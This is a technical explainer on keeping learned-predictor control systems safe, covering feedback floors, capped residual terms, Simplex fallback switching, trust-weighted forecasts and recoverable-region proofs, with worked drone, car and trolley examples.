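# Fallback controllers and feedback floors: keeping a system safe when its learned predictor fails

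## What a feedback floor is and how it is built

Many machines combine a simple controller, which reacts to the errors it measures, with a learned component that predicts what is about to happen. The feedback floor is the level of safety and performance that remains when the learned component contributes nothing, and the design aim is to make that level acceptable. For example, a small drone holding its position in wind has to tilt into the wind, and the right tilt changes with every gust. A purely reactive controller corrects the tilt only after the gust has pushed the drone off its mark and the sensors have registered the displacement. With a forecast of the gust, the controller can start tilting the drone earlier. If the forecast disappears, the drone should go back to holding its position loosely, without crashing.

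*Onboard Wind-Preview Model Predictive Control Using Pitot-Static Sensing for Multirotor UAVs* (Meere, Wisse and colleagues, 2026) measured how much anticipation helps a two-kilogram drone hovering in front of an industrial fan. The team opened a sheet in front of the fan to release a sudden gust of about 4 metres per second. Under PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot that corrects position errors after they arise, the drone's root-mean-square error was 14.4 centimetres. A predictive controller with a wind probe on a boom ahead of the drone cut this to 4.8 centimetres. When the team flew the same controller with the probe's reading fixed at zero, the error was 12.0 centimetres. Losing the preview removed three quarters of the controller's advantage, but the drone still did no worse than under PX4, which is roughly what a designer would want. The probe measured the oncoming wind directly,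 so these figures reflect the benefit of a preview, not the quality of a learned predictor.

### Feedback, feedforward and the learned predictor

A feedback controller is a rule that sets the action from the measured difference between the actual and the desired state. Feedforward is action taken on a prediction, before any error shows up in the measurements. In one dimension, write e for the drone's displacement from its mark, d for the acceleration that the wind imparts and d̂ for the forecast of d. A simple controller commands the acceleration

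u = −k₁e − k₂ė − d̂

The first two terms are feedback: a pull back toward the mark and a brake on the drone's speed. The last is feedforward. The drone's actual acceleration is u + d, so the error obeys

ë = −k₁e − k₂ė + (d − d̂)

The feedback has to handle only d − d̂, the part of the wind that the forecast missed. Without a forecast, it has to handle the whole wind, and in a steady wind this simple controller lets the drone settle at a distance d/k₁ from its target and stay there.

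A learned predictor is a component trained on data to forecast disturbances, motion or the effects of actions, and whose output influences what the system does. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum plays this role in animals. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAND*, trained a predictor for a drone that flies between obstacles in wind. Their network takes the ten most recent readings of thrust, attitude, acceleration and velocity and estimates the acceleration caused by the wind. The flight software subtracts that estimate from the commanded acceleration, as in the formula above. The network needs no wind sensor because, as *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) explains, a hovering drone's tilt and motor commands carry information about the wind. In indoor tests with fans, the drone completed 18 of 20 flights.

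The distinction between feedback and feedforward is less clear here than in the definitions. The network infers the wind from motion that the wind has already caused, so the correction can come before a large position error builds up, but not before the gust arrives.

### Three ways to combine them

In the simplest design, the feedback controller is always on and the learned part adds a term to its command. *FlowDrone* (Simon, Ren and colleagues, 2022) does this with a network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The feedback controller, PX4, computed how fast the drone should rotate and how hard the rotors should push, and the network used readings from an onboard wind sensor to add a correction to each. The network's output function capped these corrections at 0.3 radians per second and 1 newton. A fixed cap on how much of the actuator command the learned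 component may supply is called an authority limit. Over ten flights per controller in a gust of 5 metres per second, the average maximum error was 78 centimetres with PX4 alone and 44 centimetres with the network added. A related design leaves the feedback loop unchanged and adjusts its target. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (Kombo, Haseli and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned wind correction to choose the position and heading references sent to the drone's own stabilising controller.

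The Simplex architecture keeps two complete controllers and lets one act at a time. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, describes its three parts: an uncertified advanced controller, a baseline controller certified in advance to keep the machine within a safe region, and a certified decision module that switches to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave that region. The baseline controller is an example of a fallback controller, a simpler controller with its own safety argument that acts when the learned component is distrusted or absent. The decision module is a monitor, which decides at run time whether the learned component may act. It has to switch while the machine is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely.

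A designer can also leave the learned controller in charge and alter only its unsafe commands. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a filter between the controller and the machine that passes the desired command through unaltered when it can and otherwise outputs a safe one. Runtime assurance is the general name for monitoring a system in operation and overriding unsafe commands, and it also covers Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, contrasts Simplex, which switches to a backup controller, with interventions that modify the command gradually, choosing the best command the safety constraints allow.

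These designs differ in what has to happen when the learned part stops working. If the learned part is an added term, the term goes to zero and the feedback continues with no further action. With a switch, the monitor has to detect the loss and the fallback has to take over a machine that may be moving fast. A filter can keep a drone away from the walls, but it has no target position to return the drone to, so it still needs a controller whose commands it can pass.

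### Silent and active failure

A learned component can fail silently, by no longer contributing, or actively, by continuing to send wrong commands or forecasts. In the drone formula, a silent failure sets d̂ to zero and leaves the feedback to handle the whole wind, d. If the forecast instead has the right size but the wrong sign, d − d̂ equals 2d, and the drone settles twice as far from its mark as it would with no forecast. If the forecast sticks at some large value, the displacement grows with that value until the rotors run out of thrust and the formula no longer applies. An experiment that deletes the predictor or fixes its input at zero does not test active failure.

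Limiting a learned controller's authority is enough only if the feedback can overpower whatever the limit lets through. Simon and colleagues found that large rotation commands from PX4 hindered training, so in the learned version they clipped PX4's rotation command to 0.1 radians per second, a third of what the network could add. If the network's output stuck at its cap, PX4 could oppose it with at most 0.1 radians per second. The combined command would still call for a rotation of at least 0.2 radians per second, enough to tip a level drone by 45 degrees in about four seconds. This is a calculation from their published limits; they report no such fault. If the network stopped producing output instead, the failure would be milder, but it would leave PX4 flying with the clip still on, which the comparison did not test because its baseline flights used PX4 without the clip.

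Where a limit is applied matters as well as its size. Tang and colleagues limit the acceleration that their learned flight policy can request to 3 metres per second squared along each axis, but they apply this limit before subtracting the wind estimate, so it does not limit the error from subtracting a wrong estimate. The estimate is also an input to the policy, so an error in it affects the command through both the subtraction and the policy's output.

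Neural networks can fail actively in several ordinary ways. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes failures caused by inputs unlike the training data, and by small malicious changes to the input that produce a wrong output with very high confidence. A monitor that relies on the network's own confidence would miss those confident errors. The paper also notes that the software and hardware that run networks deliver results with highly variable delays, so a drone may receive a correct forecast of a gust after the gust has passed, when the forecast no longer matches the wind.

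### Safety, stability and performance

A floor can be judged on safety, stability and performance, and it can be good in one respect and poor in another. Safety means that the machine never enters a forbidden state, such as contact with a wall. Stability means that it returns to its target after a disturbance. Performance is how well it does its job, measured in units such as centimetres of error or litres of fuel. A drone that swings two metres downwind and comes back is stable, but it is not safe if there is a wall one metre downwind. A car that has pulled off the road and parked is safe but performs poorly, because it has stopped short of its destination. The parked car is in a safe state, meaning one it can remain in without further skilled action. Many machines have no safe state nearby. A hovering drone, for example, needs working control until it is on the ground.

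Adding a learned term to a working feedback controller can make some aspects of performance worse even when nothing has failed. Simon and colleagues also flew a learned term trained without wind readings. Its largest error was smaller than that of plain PX4 (58 centimetres against 78), but its mean squared error over the whole flight was larger (0.079 square metres against 0.057). PX4 alone also brought the drone back to its mark sooner than either learned version did.

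### Where the idea comes from

"Feedback floor" is not an established term. Engineers call the idea the Simplex architecture, runtime assurance, safety filters or learning-augmented control, depending on the design.

Simplex is older than the current interest in neural networks. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to introduce new control software while the system keeps running, and demonstrated it on a vapour-deposition process used in chip-making. One of that paper's authors, the computer scientist Lui Sha, made the general argument in 2001, in an article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the article, lays out the reasoning. Complexity breeds bugs, effort removes them at a diminishing rate, and budgets are finite.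 A simple model with these properties gives a program of complexity C, built with effort E, the reliability

R = e^(−C/E)

with the running time and the constants set to one. Take C = 1 and E = 10. One program that gets all the effort has a reliability of 0.90. Three independent programs that get a third of the effort each have 0.74, and a majority vote among them has 0.83, so the redundancy has made things worse. A perfect test that could pick out any correct result among the three would raise the figure to 0.98, but perfect tests are hard to come by. Simplicity is a cheaper route. A program a tenth as complex reaches 0.98 by itself on half the effort. Sha concluded that the key to reliability is a simple, dependable core that secures the critical functions, and that the degree of diversity matters much less.

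Sha later illustrated the point with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one with a timer and check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, they use the slow program instead. The result is always correct, and the sorting has a known minimum speed.

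Control is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command to a moving machine is the right one. Sha proposes the easier check of whether the command would keep the machine within the range that the simple controller can stabilise. If it would, the command can go ahead, even if it is wrong. His example of a system in use is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the 747's older, simpler control laws.

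The research agenda for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses a Simplex architecture for its runtime layer. Simplex has not always been easy to apply. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis that Sha supervised, attributed this to uncertainty about which kinds of problem Simplex solves.

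### Four questions about any floor

The simple controller may need help from elsewhere in the machine. Phan and colleagues describe a ground rover whose mission planner has a fallback for a low battery, which is to drive back to the last charging station. The remaining charge is enough only if the navigation software stays within an energy budget on the way. The baseline navigation controller guarantees this, but the advanced one does not, so the planner and the navigator have to switch together.

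A fault in the learned part can corrupt the simple one by overwriting its memory or taking the processor time it needs. Nesti and colleagues guard against this by running the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, with a hypervisor (a small program that divides up the hardware) between them. A designer can also corrupt the simple part by weakening the feedback so that the learned term will train better.

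With a switch or a filter, the monitor must intervene while the fallback can still keep the system safe. A feedback controller that never stops acting needs no handover, but the cap on the added term must be small enough for the feedback to contain any harm that term causes.

Engineers call a single event that disables both the learned component and its fallback a common-cause failure. The virtual machines that Nesti and colleagues use share one chip, so software isolation doesn't help if the chip fails. A damaged rotor can have a similar effect, because it changes how the drone responds to commands and may defeat a fallback designed for an intact one. Sha asks designers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it still functions correctly, all "under a given fault model". These checks cover chip failure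 and rotor damage only if the designer included them in that model.

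## Proofs for feedback that stays on while a learned term is added

If the feedback controller never switches off and the learned part only adds to its command, a few lines of arithmetic can bound the harm from a bad predictor. Take a machine whose state is a single number, x, its distance from the target. At each time step

next x = x + u + w

where u is the command and w is a disturbance no larger than 1 in either direction. The command is u = −kx − p, where −kx is feedback and p is a learned forecast of w. The software caps p at 1 in either direction. Substituting the command gives

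next x = (1 − k)x + (w − p)

With k = 0.5, the machine halves its old error at every step and adds a new error, w − p. If the new errors never exceed D in size, the lasting error is at most D + D/2 + D/4 + …, which is 2D. If the predictor outputs zero, D = 1 and the lasting error is at most 2. A predictor that is as wrong as possible always pushes in the same direction as the disturbance, so D = 2 and the lasting error is at most 4. With perfect forecasts, D = 0 and the error shrinks toward zero.

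As with the drone's reversed wind forecast, the worst active failure causes twice the error of a silent one, and this bound holds even if nobody detects the failure. Without the cap, the error has no bound, since a single output of −100 throws the machine about 100 units off in one step. An uncapped term can also do damage without any extreme output. If it tracks the state, so that p = −x, it changes the feedback command from −0.5x to +0.5x, and the error grows by half at every step.

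A tighter cap on p lowers the worst-case error but also limits how much accurate forecasts can help. Capping p at 0.5 reduces the worst lasting error from 4 to 3, but even perfect forecasts can then cancel only half of a full-strength disturbance and may leave an error of 1.

The actuator also needs room for both terms. At an error of 4 the feedback asks for 2 units, and the learned term can ask for 1 more in the same direction, so the largest command is 3 units. Without the learned term it would be 1. Suppose the designer reserves only 1.5 units for the feedback. A learned term stuck at −1 and a disturbance of +1 then push the machine outward by 2 units per step while the feedback pulls back by 1.5, and the machine drifts away for good. (Clipping the sum of the two terms is more forgiving. In this example an actuator with little more than 1 unit would still hold the error to 4, but the simple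 formula no longer proves it.)

The bound also assumes that the machine responds to commands as expected. If the actuator loses half its strength, the lasting error can reach 4 when the predictor outputs nothing and 6 when its output is adversarial. If the actuator's direction reverses, the feedback drives the machine away from its target, and capping the learned term doesn't help.

### Beyond one dimension

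The general form of this property is input-to-state stability. A system has it if the effect of the starting state fades and the state ends up within a distance of the target that depends only on the largest input. The inputs here are the disturbance and the learned term. An incremental version compares two runs of the same machine and bounds the distance between them by the difference in their inputs. This suits a feedback floor because one run can include the learned term and the other can omit it. In the scalar example, a learned term capped at 1 can move the machine at most 2 units from where feedback alone would have taken it.

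Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, built a controller on the incremental property. A linear feedback law stabilises the plant, and a neural network adds a "boosting" term that must stay inside a box chosen by the designer. They prove that if the state starts inside a certain region, it stays there and the input and output limits hold, for any boosting term inside the box and any disturbance of the assumed size. The limits therefore hold no matter when training stops. One condition of the proof reserves enough actuator range for the largest boosting term and leaves the rest for the feedback, as in the calculation above.

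A bigger box usually improves performance, but Ravasio and colleagues warn that it can make the protected region too small to use. If the box or the disturbances are too large, their method may fail to find a suitable feedback law. Their proof models the plant as a recurrent neural network, so the guarantee applies to the real process only if the modelling error fits within the assumed disturbance. They tested the design on a simulated pH-neutralisation process.

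Other proofs account for modelling error explicitly. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) derives a bound on the tracking error from a bound on the learned model's errors, provided the networks are "sufficiently expressive". This condition means that good weights exist, but training may not find them. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) gives a controller that keeps the state inside a chosen set, but with a learned model this guarantee holds only with a stated probability, because the bound on the model's error is probabilistic.

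### Training the added term

The feedback controller can supply the training signal for the learned term that will leave it with less to correct. In *A Hierarchical Neural-Network Model for Control and Learning of Voluntary Movement*, Kawato, Furukawa and Suzuki (1987) proposed this as an account of how people learn movements and tried it on a simulated robot arm. Feedback through the cerebral cortex takes 40 to 60 milliseconds, so a beginner has to move slowly. Meanwhile, a second network learns to compute the required command directly from the desired movement.

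This network needs an error signal expressed as a command, but nobody knows the ideal command in advance. *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020) explains that feedback-error learning uses the feedback controller's output as the error signal. This output is a cruder command than a trained network could produce, but it is good enough to learn from. In the scalar example, a steady disturbance of 1 with no forecast leaves the machine at x = 2, with a constant feedback command of −1. A learner that adjusts p until the feedback command reaches zero ends at p = 1, with no error left.

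In simulations by Kawato and colleagues, the learned model gradually replaced feedback as the main controller. The arm could then make movements that were faster and quite different from those it had practised. *Learning Trajectory and Force Control of an Artificial Muscle Arm* (Katayama and Kawato, 1990) extended the scheme to control force as well as position.

The extra speed is a problem for the feedback floor because delays and low gains make the feedback loop unstable when movements are too fast. This is also why learning has to start slowly. If an arm loses its learned model partway through a fast movement, the remaining feedback controller may be unable to make that movement on its own. The convergence theorem in the 1987 paper shows that the network's weights approach the best least-squares fit if they change slowly enough, but it does not limit the movement error.

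A learned signal can also be added to the feedback controller's input, where it works like a shift of the target. *A Forward Model at Purkinje Cell Synapses Facilitates Cerebellar Anticipatory Control* (Herreros-Alonso, Arsiwalla and Verschure, 2017) tests this in a simulation of eyes following a moving dot. Feedback alone lagged by about 100 milliseconds, and after 50 trials the lag had gone. If the learned signal disappears, the lag should return. If the signal is wrong, the feedback loop follows a displaced target, so a designer could cap the signal in units of position, which is easier to reason about than a cap on force. The paper doesn't propose such a cap.

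Roboticists call a learned term that corrects an existing controller a residual policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), a proportional controller moves a robot's gripper toward a socket, and a network trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the idea from such hand-designed controllers to later work that corrects large policies learned from demonstrations, including Policy Decorator, which caps the correction.

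Another approach is to constrain how the residual is trained. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts with a certified safe controller and a network whose output is initially zero, so the combination is safe before training begins. It constrains each training update to keep the combination stable, and it switches the network off close to the target. Safety then depends on the training procedure having enforced the constraint.

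*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) caps the residual and also suppresses any correction that opposes the base controller. In the scalar example, this second rule would cut the worst lasting error from 4 to 2, no worse than if the predictor output nothing, because the learned term could only push toward the target. But it would also remove much of the benefit of prediction, since a machine just to the right of its target sometimes needs a push further right to counter a gust from the right.

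These proofs assume that the underlying controller is safe. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes adding a capped correction, called a residual, to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The cap limits how far the correction can depart from the base model, but the base model is itself learned and has no safety argument, so removing the residual does not leave a feedback floor.

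### How much to trust a forecast

A cap fixes the learned part's influence in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, instead scale the forecast by a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, and prove how the cost depends on it. Their system is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where x can now be a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and B how the command changes it. The controller pays a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step, so Q and R set the price of error and of effort.

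The zero-trust policy is pure feedback, u = −Kx. The gain K is the one that minimises the total cost when there are no disturbances:

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Here P is a matrix, found by solving a standard equation (the Riccati equation), that measures the future cost of starting from a given state. Under this feedback, errors evolve according to F = A − BK, and they die out. The full-trust policy treats the forecasts ŵ as true and plans for them:

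uₜ = −Kxₜ − (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ(Pŵₜ + FᵀPŵₜ₊₁ + (Fᵀ)²Pŵₜ₊₂ + …)

The mixed policy, called λ-confident control, multiplies the forecast term by the trust parameter λ and leaves the feedback term −Kx unchanged, so the feedback gain K is the same for every λ.

The scalar machine fits this theory exactly. With the cost function x² + 2u², the best gain is 0.5 and the forecast term is ½ŵₜ + ¼ŵₜ₊₁ + ⅛ŵₜ₊₂ + …, a weighted average of the forecast disturbances. If no forecast exceeds 1, the learned term cannot exceed the trust parameter λ, so λ acts as an authority limit.

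Li and colleagues judge a policy by its competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of its cost to that of an ideal controller that knew every disturbance in advance. A policy's consistency is its competitive ratio when the forecasts are perfect. Its robustness is an upper bound on its competitive ratio, however bad the forecasts are. The table applies these ideas to the scalar machine under a steady disturbance of 1, with forecasts that are either right or reversed. It covers only this disturbance, so its cost ratios are illustrations, not worst cases.

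| Trust λ | Lasting error, right forecast | Lasting error, reversed forecast | Cost ratio, right forecast | Cost ratio, reversed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Half trust seems like a good compromise here because it keeps three quarters of the cost reduction from correct forecasts and incurs less than half of the extra cost from reversed ones.

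The main theorem for a fixed λ bounds the competitive ratio by

1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W̄/OPT }

OPT is the ideal controller's cost, ‖H‖ is the size of the matrix H = B(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ, and C is a constant that depends on the system and the cost weights. The forecast error ε is a sum of squared errors, each weighted by how much it affects later steps. W̄ applies the same weighting to the forecasts themselves.

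The bound is the smaller of two expressions. The one containing ε falls to 1 when λ = 1 and the forecasts are perfect, but it grows without limit as they get worse. The other depends on the size of the forecasts but not on ε, so it holds for any forecast error. This second expression is finite only because Li and colleagues assume bounded forecasts, which amounts to the cap from the scalar example. They also assume bounded disturbances and exact knowledge of A and B. A damaged rotor would violate the last assumption, because it changes B.

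### Choosing the trust while running

The right λ depends on the quality of the forecasts, which nobody knows beforehand. One rule in the 2021 paper relies fully on the forecasts until their accumulated error crosses a threshold, then ignores them permanently. With a small enough threshold, this rule has perfect consistency and, over a long run, matches the robustness of the best policy that uses no forecasts. These guarantees are the best possible, but the rule is nearly useless in practice because real forecasts always have some error, and almost any error crosses a threshold that small. Consistency and robustness don't capture this problem because they are defined only for perfect forecasts and the worst ones. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, makes the more general criticism that even the best possible pair of consistency and robustness guarantees may allow poor performance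 at small errors.

The self-tuning rule looks back over the run at each step and picks the λ that would have cost least so far. This amounts to fitting the observed disturbances to the forecasts. If the forecasts always have the right direction but twice the right size, λ settles near 0.5. The competitive ratio is then at most

1 + 2‖H‖ · ε/(OPT + Cε) + a variation term

As ε grows, the middle part levels off at 2‖H‖/C, the same value the fixed-λ bound gives for zero trust. The variation term grows when the disturbances or forecasts change a lot during the run. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a predictor with a good record suddenly fails, which is arguably when a floor matters most. In the scalar example with a steady disturbance, if the forecasts are right for 100 steps and then reverse, the fitted λ is still above 0.8 ten steps later.

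Li and colleagues tested the rule in three simulations. In the first, a robot followed a cloud-shaped path that it learned only one point at a time. The self-tuned robot converged to the path at every level of forecast error tested and performed nearly as well as with the best fixed λ. In the second, a charging station kept its batteries near a set level as electric vehicles arrived. The rule again came close to the best fixed λ, both with synthetic arrivals and with a day of real charging data. The third was CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole. The controller used a linear approximation while the simulation used the full nonlinear equations, but the rule still ranked among the best policies at both small and large errors. The forecast errors in all three simulations were random. For the robot and the charging station, the team reported the worst of several runs, which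 is a weaker test than errors chosen by an adversary.

### Mixing whole controllers

The 2021 proof covers a learned component that supplies forecasts, but many learned components map the state directly to an action. Averaging such a component with a safe controller can make the system unstable even when each is stable by itself. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for systems with at least two state variables in which the commands can move every variable independently. For almost any linear controller and any fixed weighting, some other stabilising controller makes the mixture unstable.

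An equal mixture of two stabilizing controllers can be unstable. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (a, b), which one controller changes to (4b, 0) at each step and another changes to (0, 4a). Starting from (1, 1), the first controller gives (4, 0) and then (0, 0), while the second gives (0, 4) and then (0, 0), so each brings the machine to rest in two steps. An equal mixture of the two goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), then (4, 4), and keeps doubling. Each controller alone lets one number grow and cancels it at the next step, but the mixture only half-cancels it. This cannot happen with a single state variable, so the scalar example does not show it.

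λ-confident control avoids the problem because both of its ingredients contain the same −Kx. This protection is thinner than it looks if the forecasts themselves respond to the machine's motion. The drone wind estimates of Tang and colleagues do, which creates a second feedback loop that the 2021 analysis, with all forecasts given at the start, does not cover. A cap would limit its effect whatever the forecasts depend on.

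The repair in the 2022 paper is a trust weight on the black-box policy that can only fall during a run, even if the policy starts performing well again. The weight starts at 1 and drops by at least a fixed amount at every step until the state reaches the target or the weight reaches zero, after which the linear controller acts alone. The mixing therefore ends after a limited number of steps. The proof requires the part of the dynamics missing from the linear model to be small.

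In CartPole tests, the adaptive policy used a model whose mass and length were off by about 50%, yet it kept the pole stable from large starting angles at which two of the four pre-trained agents failed. In the vehicle-charging test, the team trained an agent on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and ran it on days before and after working from home had changed charging habits. The adaptive policy matched the agent on the earlier days. On the later days, it earned an average total reward of 1951.2, compared with 1540.3 for the agent alone. This is good evidence that the method can handle a real shift in the data, though lost reward at a charging station is a mild harm.

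Li's *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) returns to mixing forecasts and extends the method to nonlinear systems with constraints. The controller blends the learned forecasts with safe default values and plans its next actions from the blend. It adjusts λ using forecast errors from a few steps earlier, once the true values are known. The new cost bound has no variation term, and Li proves that it is the best possible up to constant factors in the linear-quadratic case. For nonlinear systems, nobody has yet shown whether the bound could be tighter.

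In one simulation, a robot followed a looping path for 200 steps, with large errors intermittently added to the forecasts during the middle third. The standard predictive controller, which relied fully on the forecasts, became unstable. Li's controller cut λ to nearly zero and finished with the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested. However, Li's controller must receive the true values afterwards, without noise.

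### Low cost and hard limits

A machine can meet a bound on total cost and still hit a wall. Suppose a wall stands 3 units from the scalar machine's target, and the full-trust policy runs for 1,000 steps in a steady disturbance of 1. The learned term is right except for three consecutive steps, when its sign flips. The error goes from 0 to 2, to 3, to 3.5, and the machine hits the wall. Without the wall, the three bad steps would add 48 to an ideal total cost of about 2,000, giving a cost ratio of 1.024, close to the ideal value of 1.

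The ratio can also be high when the system is safe. When disturbances are almost zero, the ideal controller's loss is also almost zero, so a forecast stuck at 1 produces an enormous ratio even though the machine is a harmless 2 units from its target.

Stability proofs can leave a similar gap. The 2022 theorem guarantees that the state eventually shrinks exponentially, but its bound includes a factor that can grow with every step before trust reaches zero, and faster when the black-box policy is worse. The machine may therefore move far from its target before it returns. With the capped scalar design, a machine that starts within 4 units of its target stays within that range, so it cannot hit a wall further out. The region in the proof by Ravasio and colleagues gives the same kind of protection.

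Li's extension keeps the state within hard limits through a separate assumption, not through the cost ratio. From every allowed state, some command must keep the machine within its limits, and any command that looks safe under one possible forecast must be safe under all of them. Few systems meet the second condition unless the designer tightens the constraints first. For the scalar machine with walls just beyond 4 units, this could mean permitting only commands that aim within 3 units of the target, which leaves 1 unit for the disturbance. The limit then holds for any forecast and any value of λ, because that margin covers the worst disturbance.

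## Proofs for a fallback that takes over

In a Simplex design, the fallback controller is idle while the learned controller acts, so it cannot absorb a bad command, and usually no cap limits how bad the command can be. The safety proof instead restricts where the learned controller may take the machine. It may send any command, however foolish, as long as the fallback could still rescue the machine afterwards. The construction has four steps:

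1. Choose a fallback controller and write down a model of how the machine responds to commands.
2. Find a set of states, R, that contains no forbidden state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback controls it.
3. At each check, work out every state the machine could reach before the next check if the learned controller stays in charge. If all of them lie in R, let the learned controller act.
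4. Otherwise, switch to the fallback.

The proof is by induction over the checks. If the machine is in R at one check, it will still be in R at the next, by step 3 if the learned controller stays in charge and by step 2 if the fallback takes over. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it and never reaches a forbidden state.

This argument does not depend on the learned controller, so it holds equally for a well-trained network and a random number generator. It covers both silent and active failures.

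*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the largest set that meets the two conditions in step 2. Any smaller set that meets them is just as safe, but the monitor has to switch earlier.

### A braking car

Phan and colleagues illustrate the region with a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. The same reasoning applies to a car. A state is recoverable if the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the car's stopping distance. From speed v, a car that decelerates at b stops in v²/(2b), which is 33.3 metres at 20 metres per second (m/s) and 6 m/s².

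Switching at 33.3 metres would be too late, because the car keeps moving between checks. If the monitor checks every T seconds and the learned controller might accelerate at a until the next check, the car needs a distance of

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the stopping distance from the new, higher speed. With T = 0.1 seconds and a = 3 m/s², the car covers 2.0 metres and then needs 34.3 to stop. The monitor must switch at any check where the obstacle is closer than 36.4 metres. Other conditions give other distances:

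| Situation at 20 m/s | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| Dry road, check every 0.1 s, stationary obstacle | 36.4 m |
| Check every 0.5 s | 48.9 m |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 53.5 m |
| Car ahead driving away at 10 m/s, able to brake at 6 m/s² | 28.0 m |
| Vehicle approaching at 10 m/s without slowing | 71.2 m |

The wet-road figure helps only if the monitor uses it. If the monitor still switches at 36.4 metres on a wet road, the car can be travelling at 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle. The guarantee in the last row is only that the car will be stationary when the other vehicle arrives. A stopped car in the path of an oncoming vehicle is not safe, so this car needs a fallback that can also steer.

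The 36.4 metres allow for the worst command the learned controller could send. A monitor that checks the actual command can wait longer before switching. If the learned controller proposes to coast, for example, 35.3 metres is enough. Phan and colleagues list three ways to set the test. The one that needs the least computation is to shrink R by the greatest distance the state could move in one step, and to switch whenever the machine is outside the smaller region. A monitor can also simulate the proposed command for one step. If the model contains uncertainty, the monitor has to compute every state the command might lead to.

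### Computing the region

For the car, a one-line physics calculation gives the recoverable region, but most machines need a more general method. As Foo explains, Sha's method uses a Lyapunov function V, a quantity like energy that falls as the fallback brings the machine to its target. Because V falls, the machine cannot leave a level set, which is the set of states where V is below some fixed value.

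Take a trolley on a straight track, with a wall 2 metres to either side of its target. The motor can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s² in either direction. The fallback commands the acceleration u = −x − v, where x is the trolley's position and v its velocity. Let V = x² + v². Under the fallback, V changes at the rate

2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v²

which is never positive. On a graph of position against velocity, every circle around the origin is therefore a boundary that the trolley cannot cross outward. A circle of radius 2 would just fit between the walls. However, the fallback may command up to 1.41 times the radius, and the motor can deliver only 2 m/s², so the largest circle that the proof allows has a radius of 1.41.

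With more state variables, the circle becomes an ellipsoid. For linear machines, standard software can find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the constraints by solving linear matrix inequalities. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses barrier certificates for machines that combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates the states that the fallback can reach from the forbidden ones.

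A third method, reachability analysis, does not need such a function. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start from a small set of states and compute which states the fallback could take the machine to, continuing until no new ones appear. If the resulting set contains no forbidden states, it can serve as R. The software has to overestimate the reachable states, because no algorithm can compute them exactly for every machine of this kind.

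Foo's slides add that engineers may have to map a region by experiment for processes without a precise model, such as some chemical plants. This may be good engineering, but it gives weaker assurance than a proof.

### What the proof assumes

The induction is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. The model of the machine must be correct, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure such as a damaged rotor can make it wrong. Disturbances must also stay within the assumed bound. A 5% downhill slope takes about 0.5 m/s² off the car's braking and adds the same amount to its acceleration, which raises the switching distance from 36.4 metres to almost 40.

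The monitor also needs accurate information about the machine's state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, but real sensors give only estimates. The machine must also start inside R. If the designer turns the monitor on when the car is already 30 metres from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the proof does not cover what happens next.

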